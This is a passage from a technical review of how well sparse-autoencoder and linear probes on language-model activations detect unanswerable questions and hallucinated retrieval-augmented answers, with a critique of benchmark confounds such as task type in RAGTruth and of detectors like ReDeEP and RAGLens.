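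The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the failures. Heindrich and colleagues reworded the instruction around the SQuAD passages in five ways, for example by calling the passage an "excerpt" and the question an "inquiry", and neither kind of detector was sensitive to the changes. They had some reason to check, because Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024) that mismatched formats could harm SAE probes.

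### Other training data and more latents

Heindrich and colleagues got considerably worse results when they trained on 2,000 BoolQ questions and tested on the other datasets. They suggest this is because BoolQ's creators made its unanswerable questions by pairing a passage from one example with a question from another, which produces only one type of unanswerable question. A detector can do well on such data by detecting that the passage and question have different topics, but that would help little on SQuAD, where the unanswerable questions look plausible and are about the same topic as the passage.

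The researchers also tried combining latents, in case several narrow ones together made a general detector. They built each larger group from the best smaller ones. To find groups of three, for example, they tried adding each of the 500 best single latents to each of the 50 best pairs. Larger groups, of up to five latents, were more accurate on the training dataset. On the other datasets, they did not improve on the best single latent, and some did worse.

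The selection procedure may explain this. It adds a latent to a group because the latent corrects errors that the group still makes on SQuAD, and some of those errors are specific to SQuAD. The procedure does not take into account how well the latent works on other datasets.

### A missing latent or a failed selection

An SAE probe can fail on new data because the dictionary has no latent that works there, or because it has one but the selection procedure chose another. Suppose latent A is 80% accurate on SQuAD and 55% on BoolQ, while latent B is 70% accurate on SQuAD and 82% on BoolQ. Selection on SQuAD picks A, which fails on BoolQ even though B was available. If no latent in the dictionary gets above 55% on BoolQ, no selection procedure can help, and someone has to train a different SAE.

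Heindrich and colleagues' most important result is that many of their failures came from selecting the wrong latents. When they selected latents on each dataset separately, the best single latent was more than 80% accurate on every dataset. Even at layer 20, where latents selected on SQuAD transferred poorly, there were good latents for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but selecting on SQuAD had not picked them.

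Luck alone can't explain accuracies that high, even with 131,000 latents to choose from. If every latent classified 600 questions at random, independently of the others, the best would reach about 59% accuracy.

The result shows that the dictionary has a good latent for each dataset, but not that any one latent is good for all of them. The latent that works on the equations may respond to undefined letters, and the one that works on celebrities may respond to famous names. Heindrich and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a broad concept among several narrower latents. If so, the dictionary may have no general latent for answerability, and better selection would find only better narrow latents. The researchers also compared the directions of the top latents and found that they had little in common with one another or with the linear probes.

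Some of the study's other results look more like cases where the SAE lacks a suitable latent. With unofficial SAEs for Llama 3, the researchers found no latent that was accurate enough, even on the training dataset. In Gemma 2 2B and in models without instruction tuning, the best latents reached only about 70% accuracy. Those models may represent answerability less clearly, in which case the SAE is not the cause of the low accuracy. The main findings therefore rest on a single model family. Heindrich and colleagues also present most of the transfer results as plots, which are too coarse to compare detectors whose scores differ by only a few percentage points.

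Alternatively, the dictionary may have the right direction but the encoder may compute the wrong value for it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a toy example in which an SAE failed on a new combination of concepts even after training with the true concept values as labels, whereas sparse coding recovered all the concepts.

### Selecting without the target data

If the selected latents fail on a new dataset, choosing others with labelled examples from that dataset means the result no longer measures transfer. A latent chosen and tested on BoolQ is an in-distribution detector, and anyone with those labels could also train a linear probe on them. Reporting the best BoolQ result among several latents selected on SQuAD is a milder form of the same mistake, since it uses the test results to make the choice.

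A fairer method would select latents using several source datasets and exclude the target dataset. Ferrando and colleagues' rule for entity latents could be adapted to rank answerability latents by their lowest accuracy across SQuAD, IDK and BoolQ, with the equations reserved for testing. In the example above, latent B would rank above latent A because its lowest score is 70%, compared with 55% for latent A. Heindrich and colleagues selected latents using one dataset at a time. They call their selection methods simple and argue that this reflects their point that existing methods cannot reliably find latents that generalise.

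### When only the threshold fails

A latent can score low accuracy on a new dataset and still separate answerable from unanswerable questions, if its values have shifted. Suppose its value is 1 for answerable SQuAD questions and 3 for unanswerable ones, so the best threshold is 2. If its values are 4 for answerable equations and 6 for unanswerable ones, the detector classifies every equation as unanswerable and scores 50%, even though the latent's AUROC is 1. Heindrich and colleagues kept the slope and intercept from SQuAD and measured accuracy, so a shift like this could explain some of the failures they found.

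Lavi and colleagues found such shifts using difference-of-means directions instead of directions from an SAE. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT on SQuAD, RepliQA (which uses documents that are not on the web), Natural Questions (real user queries) and MuSiQue (questions that require several facts). They computed a direction for each layer at several token positions, and then had to choose among them.

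The researchers steered the model with each direction and chose between them by the effect on its output rather than by accuracy. They prompted the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage did not contain the answer, and selected the direction that most increased the odds of the first token of that word. This favours a direction that the model can use to decide whether to answer, so a dataset's accidental cues should have less influence on which direction is chosen.

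On the dataset that supplied the training examples, a logistic regression classifier caught about 87% of the unanswerable questions and the chosen direction about 83%. On the other datasets, the classifier's detection rate fell by an average of 30.2% and the direction's by 7.4%. When answerable questions were counted too, the direction transferred better to three of the four datasets. On the fourth, MuSiQue, the classifier did better by 8.4% to 12.2%.

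The experiment doesn't show that choosing by effect caused the improvement. The classifier was a logistic regression, and its direction can be influenced by correlations that hold only in the training data, as in the earlier example with sentence length. A difference of means chosen by accuracy would have been the right control.

When Lavi and colleagues plotted the scores, the direction still separated answerable from unanswerable questions on each dataset, but the best threshold differed between datasets. Resetting the threshold with labelled examples from the new dataset raised the average advantage over the classifier on those three datasets from 8.14% to 9.73%. The examples were used to fit only one number, but the classifier kept its original threshold.

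## Both detectors on document-based answers: the RAGTruth test

The answerability detectors judge a question before the model writes anything. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE probes and linear probes on finished answers that a model wrote from a supplied document. It also tests a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), the older SAPLMA network and ReDeEP, a detector designed for this kind of answer. Its most useful finding is that a rule that never examines the answer scores almost as well on the RAGTruth benchmark as the published detectors.

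### Three tasks with different error rates

Many chat systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave 2,965 such prompts to six language models and collected 17,790 answers. The prompts cover three tasks:

- In question answering, the model answers an everyday question from three retrieved passages.
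- In data-to-text writing, it describes a restaurant or bar from a record in JSON, a format that lists field names and values, and up to three customer reviews.
- In summarisation, it summarises a news article.

Human annotators marked every stretch of text that the source did not support. In one answer about ultrasound scans, the model recommended weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures, while the source gave weeks 24 to 30. Two annotators worked on each answer independently, and they agreed on whether it contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases and on the exact text in 78.8%.

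Under RAGTruth's strict standard, a true detail that the source doesn't mention counts as a hallucination, and so does treating an empty field in the JSON record as a "no". An answer is labeled "hallucinated" if the annotators marked anything in it, and the detectors in this comparison predict that one label per answer. Researchers still use the benchmark. *LUMINA* (2025) evaluates a detector on it, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also scores whole answers.

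Niu and colleagues set aside 150 prompts per task for testing. The answers that Meta's Llama-2-7B gave to them have very different error rates:

| Task | Hallucinated | Supported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 | 27 | 82.0% |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 | 34.7% |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 | 34.0% |
| All three | 226 | 224 | 50.2% |

### A rule that ignores the answer

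Dubanowska and colleagues used this imbalance to build a naive rule, which flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 supported ones. For a detector with only two possible scores, the AUROC is the average of the true-positive rate and one minus the false-positive rate:

(1 + 123/226 − 27/224) / 2 ≈ 0.712.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) reported 0.733 and 0.746 for the two versions of its detector on the same model, and 0.704 for SAPLMA. On Llama-2-13B, the naive rule gets 0.809 and the better version of ReDeEP gets 0.824.

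ReDeEP measures how closely each new token's activation resembles those of the document tokens that certain attention heads focus on. It also measures how much the later feed-forward layers, where transformers seem to store many learned facts, change the prediction of the next token. It gives an answer a high hallucination score when the resemblance is weak and the change is large.

When Dubanowska and colleagues scored the first version separately on each task, its AUROC was 0.636 for question answering, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for data-to-text, where it did worse than guessing. On all three tasks pooled, it was 0.732. A pooled score can be higher than every single-task score because AUROC compares every hallucinated answer with every supported one, including answers from different tasks. Of the 226 × 224 = 50,624 pairs, only 13,466 (27%) contain two answers from the same task. Another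 48% match a hallucinated data-to-text answer with a supported answer from another task, and a detector can get all of these right by recognising JSON.

Based on the published scores, ReDeEP orders about 55% of pairs correctly within tasks and about 80% across tasks. The naive rule is right for 79% of the across-task pairs, counting ties as half. Someone who knows only which task the model was doing could therefore match nearly all of ReDeEP's apparent skill.

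The confound also weakens part of the evidence for ReDeEP's account of why hallucinations happen. ReDeEP found that 1,006 of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads had a higher average document score on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. This comparison also pooled the tasks, and data-to-text accounts for about 48% of the hallucinated training answers but 13% of the truthful ones. Data-to-text answers may score lower because prose resembles a JSON record less than it resembles an article. The paper's interventions on the heads and feed-forward layers avoid this problem because they used only truthful answers, but they measured how well the model predicted those answers rather than how often it hallucinated.

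A probe can detect the task. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's last-layer activations to recognise the JSON prompts, and it scored every JSON prompt in the test set above every other prompt. They don't blame the benchmark, because Niu and colleagues had reported their own results for each task. Pooling answers from all six models would add a second shortcut, recognising which model wrote the answer, because GPT-4 hallucinated in 14% of its answers and Mistral-7B in 66%.

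### Building the SAE classifier

For the SAE classifier, Dubanowska and colleagues used existing SAEs for layers 12 to 15 of Llama-2-7B and rescaled each latent to run from 0 to 1. They took either each latent's value at the last token of the answer or its maximum over the prompt and the answer. The classifier received either all the latents or only the 4,096 that differed most between hallucinated and supported training answers. They chose 4,096 because the model's raw activation has that many entries.

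Kantamneni and colleagues' probes used 16 or 128 latents, while this experiment used 4,096, which is too many to realistically review for confounds. It therefore tests latents as inputs to a large classifier and doesn't show how well a short, readable list would work. The version that did best on the pooled tasks took the maximum over the prompt, which makes the task shortcut easy to use because any latent that responds to JSON will have a high value for every data-to-text answer.

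The linear probe was a logistic regression on the raw activation at the last token. The researchers trained one for each layer and reported the one from layer 15, which did best.

### Little difference within a task

The table gives the scores that Dubanowska and colleagues report as AUROC for Llama-2-7B, the only model with an SAE classifier:

| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | All three |
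|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Random forest | 0.682 | 0.523 | 0.641 | 0.699 |
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
| SAE classifier | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.618 | 0.711 |

On single tasks, the SAE classifier and logistic regression perform about equally well. Their scores differ by around 0.02, and each score has a standard error of about 0.04 or 0.05. The comparison slightly favors the SAE classifier, because its row gives the best combination of layer and pooling for each task, whereas logistic regression used layer 15 throughout. If the researchers chose these combinations using the test answers, the SAE scores are also somewhat inflated.

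On the pooled tasks, logistic regression beats the SAE classifier by 0.084, and the SAE classifier does no better than the naive rule. The 0.084 gap is too large to be sampling noise, but it may have little to do with hallucination, for two reasons besides the task shortcut.

The "AUROC" given for the SAE classifier is really its balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of hallucinated answers it flagged and the share of supported answers it passed. In question answering, it flagged 41 of the 52 hallucinated answers and passed 62 of the 98 supported ones, which gives 0.711. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. The pooled SAE classifier flagged 64% of the test answers, which matches the share of hallucinations in the official training set, but only 50% of the test answers were hallucinated. A better threshold might have raised its score. The logistic regression and random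 forest scores also look like balanced accuracies, while those of ReDeEP and SAPLMA are true AUROCs. The table therefore probably understates how well the SAE classifier, logistic regression and random forest rank answers.

The other is that the classifiers may not have been tested on the same answers. The data-to-text scores of logistic regression and the random forest fit the official test set of 123 hallucinated and 27 supported answers less well than a set of 133 and 22, which is what a random 15% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text answers would contain. With a random split, the training and test sets would have similar hallucination rates, so logistic regression would not have the threshold problem. The naive rule would score only about 0.68, so logistic regression's lead over it would be larger than the table shows.

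The results for other models add little to the comparison because they have no SAE column. They also contain at least one likely copying error, since the random forest's four summary scores for Llama-3-8B match those for Llama-2-7B to four decimal places.

### Transfer between tasks and datasets

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained each detector on one task and tested it on the others. They also included SQuAD, which Heindrich and colleagues used to study answerability. For SQuAD, the model answered the questions, and Llama-3 70B labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer.

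| Trained on | Tested on | Logistic regression | SAE classifier | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Data-to-text | 0.514 | 0.500 | 0.593 |
| Question answering | Summaries | 0.533 | 0.500 | 0.567 |
| Data-to-text | Question answering | 0.560 | 0.500 | 0.458 |
| Data-to-text | Summaries | 0.446 | 0.500 | 0.559 |
| Summaries | Question answering | 0.528 | 0.505 | 0.479 |
| Summaries | Data-to-text | 0.511 | 0.500 | 0.653 |
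| All of RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.514 | 0.485 | 0.552 |
| SQuAD | All of RAGTruth | 0.448 | 0.500 | – |

Most of these scores are close to chance. SAPLMA's 0.653 is the main exception, but it is based on only 27 supported answers, and with so many tests, one such score could be luck. Training only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, the closest match to SQuAD, didn't help either. Logistic regression scored 0.509 on SQuAD and the SAE classifier scored 0.489.

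When trained on SQuAD itself, logistic regression reached 0.686 and the SAE classifier 0.668, so the SQuAD answers are not unusually hard to classify. Both did little better than chance on SQuAD when trained on RAGTruth instead. ReDeEP scored only 0.516 when the researchers evaluated it directly on SQuAD, so it was near chance even without a change of dataset.

In the reverse direction, the pooled 0.448 for logistic regression is lower than its score on any single task (0.506 for question answering, 0.541 for data-to-text and 0.492 for summaries). The task confound can also explain this. The probe trained on SQuAD seems to have classified nearly all the data-to-text answers as supported, even though most of them are hallucinated.

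### Whether detection on new data is out of reach

Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution generalisation is "currently out of reach". Their experiments show that detectors trained in this way fail when applied unchanged to another task. The experiments are weaker evidence that the activations contain no transferable signal.

The SAE classifier flagged every answer in five of the six transfers between tasks, and all but one in the sixth. The classifier trained on SQuAD flagged every answer in RAGTruth. Any detector that flags every answer gets a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500, even if only the best threshold has shifted, as Lavi and colleagues found with answerability. An AUROC computed from the SAE classifier's continuous scores would show whether its threshold had shifted in the same way.

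The choice of layer also weakens the transfer tests. The researchers kept the settings that scored best on the pooled tasks, and a pooled score rewards layers that reveal the task. With those settings, some detectors did poorly even on the task they were trained on, so they had little to transfer. Logistic regression scored only 0.572, 0.556 and 0.601 when trained and tested on the same task, and the SAE classifier trained on data-to-text answers flagged every answer in its own task too.

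Using only the last token may also have caused the detectors to miss errors. RAGTruth answers average 131 words, and the last token may retain little information about an early error, such as a wrong opening time. Logistic regression used only the last token. The SAE classifier did the same in the tests between RAGTruth and SQuAD, although taking the maximum over all tokens had worked better on pooled RAGTruth. RAGLens, a later detector that pools SAE latents over the whole answer, scores higher on RAGTruth.

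The training set was also small and narrow, with about 2,500 answers from one model, or roughly 800 to 900 for a single task, each with a single label for the whole answer. Obeso and colleagues had about ten times as many answers, with labels for individual entities, and their linear probe transferred well to medical prompts. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) reports that probes also work on text from other models. Both kinds of transfer are easier than going from RAGTruth to SQuAD, because the task and the meaning of the label stay the same. Between RAGTruth and SQuAD, the label changes from "contains an unsupported detail" to "disagrees with the reference answer", so a detector could learn the first perfectly and still do badly on the second.

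Dubanowska and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations, writing that new methods could change the results and that transfer may be much better between some pairs of datasets or with narrower definitions of hallucination. In the comparison between the two kinds of probe, SAE latents gave no measurable advantage on new data, and nothing in these tests suggests that their supposed resistance to confounds helped.

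### Guidelines for testing a detector

The Samsung researchers recommend starting with a rigorous definition of hallucination, then comparing any new detector with simple linear probes and with naive rules built from properties of the training data. Such a rule could use task type, but it could also use answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length-based rules can rival complex detectors. Length could also help detect hallucinations on RAGTruth, where longer answers tend to contain more hallucinations and data-to-text answers are the longest on average.

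They also want researchers to train or tune a detector on one dataset and evaluate it on another, even if the detector isn't a trained classifier. ReDeEP is an example, because its users must still choose how many attention heads and layers to include and how to weight them. For Llama-3-8B, Sun and colleagues used three heads and 30 layers on RAGTruth but one head and one layer on Dolly, a second set of document-based tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.501 on Dolly with settings tuned on RAGTruth, compared with 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly.

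Another check is whether the detector's outputs are logically consistent. If it labels a statement true, it should label the negation false, and it should give "neither A nor B" the same label as "not A and not B". This check would expose faults like SAPLMA's failure on negated sentences.

Finally, a detector should try to locate the error within the answer. RAGTruth's annotations make it possible to test this, but Dubanowska and colleagues knew of no one who had done so with a method based purely on activations. Obeso and colleagues' token-level probes do something similar for invented entities.

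Dubanowska and colleagues doubt that one detector can cover every kind of hallucination and suggest narrower targets. One is whether the model knows a given entity, which Ferrando and colleagues studied. Another is how a model switches between the document and its own memory. This matters for RAGTruth because a true fact from memory counts as an error in that test.

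## Pooling SAE latents over a whole answer

RAGLens uses SAE latents from every token of an answer instead of only the last one, and it is the strongest published case for using SAEs to detect unsupported answers. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAGLens reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 on two benchmarks and outperformed every method it was compared with. But the SAE is only one part of RAGLens, so the gain might come from another part.

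### From tokens to a score

The language model processes the prompt, the document and the finished answer, and an SAE encodes the activation at each answer token. RAGLens doesn't use the latents of the document's tokens, but attention heads carry information from the document to the answer tokens, so a latent can still respond to a mismatch between the document and the answer.

RAGLens then keeps each latent's highest value over the T tokens of the answer:

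z̄ₖ = max over t of zₜₖ.

Pooling gives one list of values per answer, whatever the answer's length. For Llama-2-7B, Xiong and colleagues used a public SAE with 131,072 latents. No public SAE existed for Llama-2-13B, so they trained their own.

The researchers next rank the latents by their mutual information with the label, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about the label are removed by knowing a latent's value. If half of the answers are hallucinated, a perfect latent scores 1 bit and an irrelevant one scores 0. To estimate a latent's score, they sort the training answers into 50 bins by its value and compare the labels across bins. They keep the 1,000 highest-ranked latents. Unlike a difference in means, this ranking doesn't favour latents with large values, though it can still select near-duplicates.

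The last step is a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one learned curve per latent:

log-odds of hallucination = β₀ + f₁(z̄₁) + f₂(z̄₂) + … + f₁₀₀₀(z̄₁₀₀₀).

Logistic regression is the special case of a GAM in which every curve is a straight line. A GAM can also learn that a latent raises the risk by the same amount whenever it fires, however strongly. Suppose β₀ is −0.5, a latent for unsupported dates adds 1.4, and a latent for words copied from the document subtracts 0.3. The total is 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.65. Each curve depends on only one latent, so a reader can see how much each latent contributed to the total.

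### A theorem about rare firings

Xiong and colleagues justify the maximum with a theorem about a single latent. Let p₁ be the chance that the latent fires on any one token of a hallucinated answer, p₀ the same chance for a supported answer, p̄ the average of the two, and π the share of answers that are hallucinated. The theorem assumes that:

- given the label, the latent fires on each token independently of the others;
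- when it fires, its strength has the same distribution for both labels;
- firings are so rare that Tp̄, the expected number per answer, is far below 1.

The mutual information between the pooled value and the label is then approximately

I ≈ [π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2)] × T(p₁ − p₀)² / p̄ bits.

The proof uses the fact that a latent this rare almost never fires twice in one answer. The maximum therefore carries little information beyond whether the latent fired at all, which has a probability of about Tp₁ or Tp₀. The information in this yes-or-no event grows with the squared difference between these probabilities, divided by their average. The squared difference scales as T² and the average as T, so the information scales as T.

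For example, take 100-token answers, half of them hallucinated, and a latent that fires on 0.15% of tokens in hallucinated answers and 0.05% in supported ones. The formula gives

0.180 × 100 × 0.001² / 0.001 ≈ 0.018 bits.

Calculated exactly, the information in whether the latent fired is also 0.018 bits. The latent fires somewhere in 13.9% of the hallucinated answers and 4.9% of the supported ones, so its AUROC as an on-off detector would be only about 0.55. At the last token alone, the latent would provide 0.00018 bits, a hundredth as much. Pooling can therefore recover a signal that almost never appears at the last token, but a good detector still has to combine many such latents.

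The theorem supports using all the tokens more than it supports using the maximum. If a latent fires at most once in an answer, its mean activation is its maximum divided by the number of tokens, T, so for answers of equal length the mean and the maximum contain the same information.

Its assumptions also hold only roughly. The SAE for Llama-2-7B keeps 192 latents active per token, so the average latent fires on about 0.15% of tokens, or about 0.25 times in a 170-token answer. That is fairly rare, but the latents RAGLens selects may fire more often. Firings also tend to cluster, because a latent for opening hours will probably respond to several neighbouring tokens.

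A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes hallucinated and supported answers have the same length. If a latent fires on 0.1% of tokens regardless of the label, it will fire at least once in 18% of 200-token answers but only 9.5% of 100-token ones. On a benchmark where longer answers contain more errors, max pooling makes this irrelevant latent look informative, and RAGLens could select hundreds like it.

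### Scores on RAGTruth and Dolly

In the main comparison, each Llama-2 model judges answers it wrote itself. Xiong and colleagues compare RAGLens with about twenty methods. The table gives AUROC for some of the strongest and for perplexity. ITI uses probes on attention heads, P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true, and RAGAS prompts a model to check the answer against the document.

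| Detector | RAGTruth, 7B | Dolly, 7B | RAGTruth, 13B | Dolly, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.857 |
| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| ITI | 0.671 | 0.549 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
| SAPLMA | 0.711 | 0.650 | 0.803 | 0.709 |
| P(True) | 0.709 | 0.619 | 0.850 | 0.642 |
| RAGAS | 0.729 | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.641 |
| Perplexity | 0.509 | 0.683 | 0.509 | 0.683 |

RAGLens clearly leads on RAGTruth, although these scores pool the three tasks and so include the task-type confound. No baseline in the table is a plain logistic regression on the raw activations. Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic regression scored 0.795 on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, probably measured as balanced accuracy, while RAGLens's balanced accuracy is 0.758. The simpler detector may therefore be just as accurate, though the two may have been tested on different answers.

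The Dolly results are much less certain. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of only about 100 answers, which would give each AUROC a standard error of around 0.04 and put the 0.015 lead over ReDeEP with the 13B model well within sampling error. Xiong and colleagues split the Dolly answers into halves, select latents and fit the GAM on one half, and test on the other. If they also used 50 bins here, a half of about 50 answers would leave roughly one answer in each bin. Any latent with a different value for every answer would then get the maximum possible score, even if it were unrelated to hallucination. The ranking could hardly separate useful latents from useless ones, so that task would fall mostly to the GAM.

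### Which parts of the pipeline help

An appendix gives separate scores for each RAGTruth task and changes one part of RAGLens at a time. The numbers are AUROCs for Llama-2-7B.

| Tokens | Latents | Classifier | Summaries | Question answering | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | Selected | GAM | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.830 |
| All, maximum | All | Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
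| All, maximum | Selected | Logistic regression | 0.766 | 0.847 | 0.801 |
| All, maximum | Selected | GAM | 0.819 | 0.884 | 0.845 |

Two changes that aren't specific to SAEs raise scores within each task, where the task-type confound doesn't apply. Using each latent's maximum over the answer instead of its value at the last token adds about 0.07 on summaries and question answering and 0.016 on data-to-text. Replacing logistic regression with the GAM adds another 0.04 to 0.05 on every task.

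The effect of pooling also fits Dubanowska and colleagues' results. Their last-token logistic regression scored 0.638 on summaries and 0.690 on question answering. Last-token RAGLens has almost the same balanced accuracies, 0.629 and 0.691, and max pooling raises them to 0.697 and 0.772.

These single-task scores may also be confounded. Where Xiong and colleagues report results for separate tasks and other datasets, their score for RAGTruth as a whole is 0.881, compared with 0.841 in their main comparison. This is probably because the later tests use answers from all six models in RAGTruth. If so, the detector could use the shortcut of recognising which model wrote an answer, and the training set would be about six times as large as Dubanowska and colleagues'.

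Other tests varied which latents the GAM took as input. On summaries and question answering, latents from the middle layers worked best, while the choice of layer made little difference on data-to-text tasks. When the researchers cut the number of latents from 1,024 towards 1, performance fell gradually if they kept the top-ranked latents and much faster if they kept random ones.

They also compared latents before and after the SAE's activation rule. On Llama-3.2-1B, the pre-activations gave higher accuracy on all three datasets tested, including 78.1% against 76.1% on RAGTruth and 68.7% against 56.4% on TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries. The same pattern held for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. Pre-activations are rarely zero, so the theorem about rare firings doesn't apply to them. This version uses the SAE only as a fixed list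 of directions and makes no use of its sparsity after training.

### Transfer to other tasks and datasets

Xiong and colleagues trained RAGLens on one dataset and tested it on others. Besides RAGTruth and TofuEval, they used AggreFact, in which older summarisation systems such as BART and T5 wrote the summaries. These are the AUROCs for Llama-2-7B:

| Trained on | RAGTruth | AggreFact | TofuEval |
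|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

A detector trained on RAGTruth scores only 0.02 to 0.03 lower on the other datasets than detectors trained on them, or about 0.05 lower with Llama-2-13B. Xiong and colleagues attribute this small drop to the variety of tasks in RAGTruth. But RAGTruth is also the largest of the three datasets, and they didn't test a varied training set against an equally large but uniform one. The detector trained on AggreFact does little better than chance on RAGTruth, and slightly worse than chance with Llama-2-13B (0.467).

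Between the tasks of RAGTruth, transfer depends heavily on the direction:

| Trained on | Summaries | Question answering | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.644 |
| Question answering | 0.708 | 0.884 | 0.661 |
| Data-to-text | 0.539 | 0.662 | 0.845 |

Dubanowska and colleagues found almost no transfer between these same tasks, but their fixed threshold may explain part of the disagreement. If the six models' answers are pooled, recognising which model wrote an answer would also help on every RAGTruth task. It would help much less on AggreFact, whose summaries come from other systems, so the 0.802 there is the most convincing transfer result.

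The transfer tests compare the SAE detector only with each model's own judgement, which the researchers obtained by asking the model to reason step by step about whether an answer was faithful to its document. Llama-2-7B scored close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.57, so almost any working detector would beat it. Because the tests don't include a linear probe, they can't show whether SAE latents transfer better than raw activations.

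The tests show that a detector based on one model can judge text from other models. Detectors based on larger models did better, and those based on Llama-2 were about as good as those based on newer models of similar size. Qwen3-0.6B could judge answers fairly well on AggreFact and TofuEval when asked, but its SAE detector did worse than those based on the larger models.

### Explanations for the user

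The GAM's curves show which latents raised the score, and the tokens where those latents have the highest values show which part of the answer raised it. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the most useful latents fires around unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the document gives no age. The score rises steadily with this latent's value. Another latent fires on important words that the document supports, and the score falls as its value rises.

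Xiong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write the descriptions from 24 examples per latent. To test the description of the latent for numbers and times, they asked GPT-5 to predict the latent's values on 24 new examples from the description alone. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.67, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.85. The description clearly relates to what the latent does but leaves much of its behaviour unexplained.

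A latent for numbers might fire on any number, supported or not. The researchers checked this with another latent from the same model by editing the documents. In one case, a news article said a medal was available again from January 1, and the model's summary added the year 2021. The latent fired on the date. It stayed active when they changed the article to say 2023, but its value dropped when they changed the article to say 2021. In a question-answering example, its value also dropped when they removed the passages. The latent therefore seems to respond to a conflict with the document rather than to false numbers in general.

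The researchers chose these examples by hand and tested a single latent instead of the whole detector. This matters because a probe can often do well without using the document. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, an audit presented at ICML 2026, tested probes on the answer alone and then with the question and document included. On a set of financial questions about long documents, a probe with full access had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.97, and the answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above the baseline. Running RAGLens with and without the documents would show how much of its score depends on comparing the answers with them.

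Xiong and colleagues also used RAGLens to correct 450 answers by Llama-2-7B. In one prompt, they told the model that its answer contained hallucinations and asked for a revision. In the other, they also listed the suspicious phrases that RAGLens had found. The table gives the share of answers that each judge labeled as hallucinated.

| Judge | Original | After a general warning | With phrases listed |
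|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| Two people, 45 answers | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

According to every judge, listing the phrases helped more than a general warning, but by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The judges' assessments of the original answers differ by far more than that. A control that listed random phrases, or phrases found by a token-level linear probe, would show whether the improvement came from RAGLens's choice of phrases.

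The latents were less useful for preventing errors directly. Raising the latent for numbers and times made the model write "an unspecified age" instead of inventing an age. Other latents fired only on the hallucinated word, which is too late to prevent it.

### The same idea on GPT-4o

RAGLens was not the first detector to combine SAE latents with max pooling. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested three kinds of probe on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

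- a logistic regression on the raw activation at the last token;
- a "prompted" probe, which appends a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and then uses the last token's activation;
- an SAE probe, which takes each latent's maximum over the tokens and fits a logistic regression to the 1,000 latents with the largest difference in means.

Their SAE had about 512,000 latents. They trained it on 136 billion tokens, then on another 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. The probes had four tasks, each with 80% of its data available for training.

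| Task | Labelled examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 2,610 passages | 522 |
| Violence | the same passages | 522 |
| Wrong answers to SimpleQA questions | 10,000 answers | 2,030 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | about 10,000 reviews | 1,706 |

SimpleQA consists of short factual questions that OpenAI selected because GPT-4o tended to get them wrong. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions for which all five were correct or all five were wrong. No question appeared in both the training and test sets. But since all the answers to a question have the same label, a probe could score well by detecting which questions GPT-4o can't answer, without using any information about the answer itself. The filter also removes questions that GPT-4o answers correctly only some of the time, which are probably among the hardest to classify.

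All three probes detected wrong SimpleQA answers much better than GPT-4o did when asked directly. With plenty of training data, the max-pooled SAE probe and the prompted probe performed about equally well across the tasks, and both generally beat the last-token probe. With little data, the prompted probe was the best choice. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when labels are plentiful, an SAE is available, and there isn't enough computing power to run the model again with an extra question.

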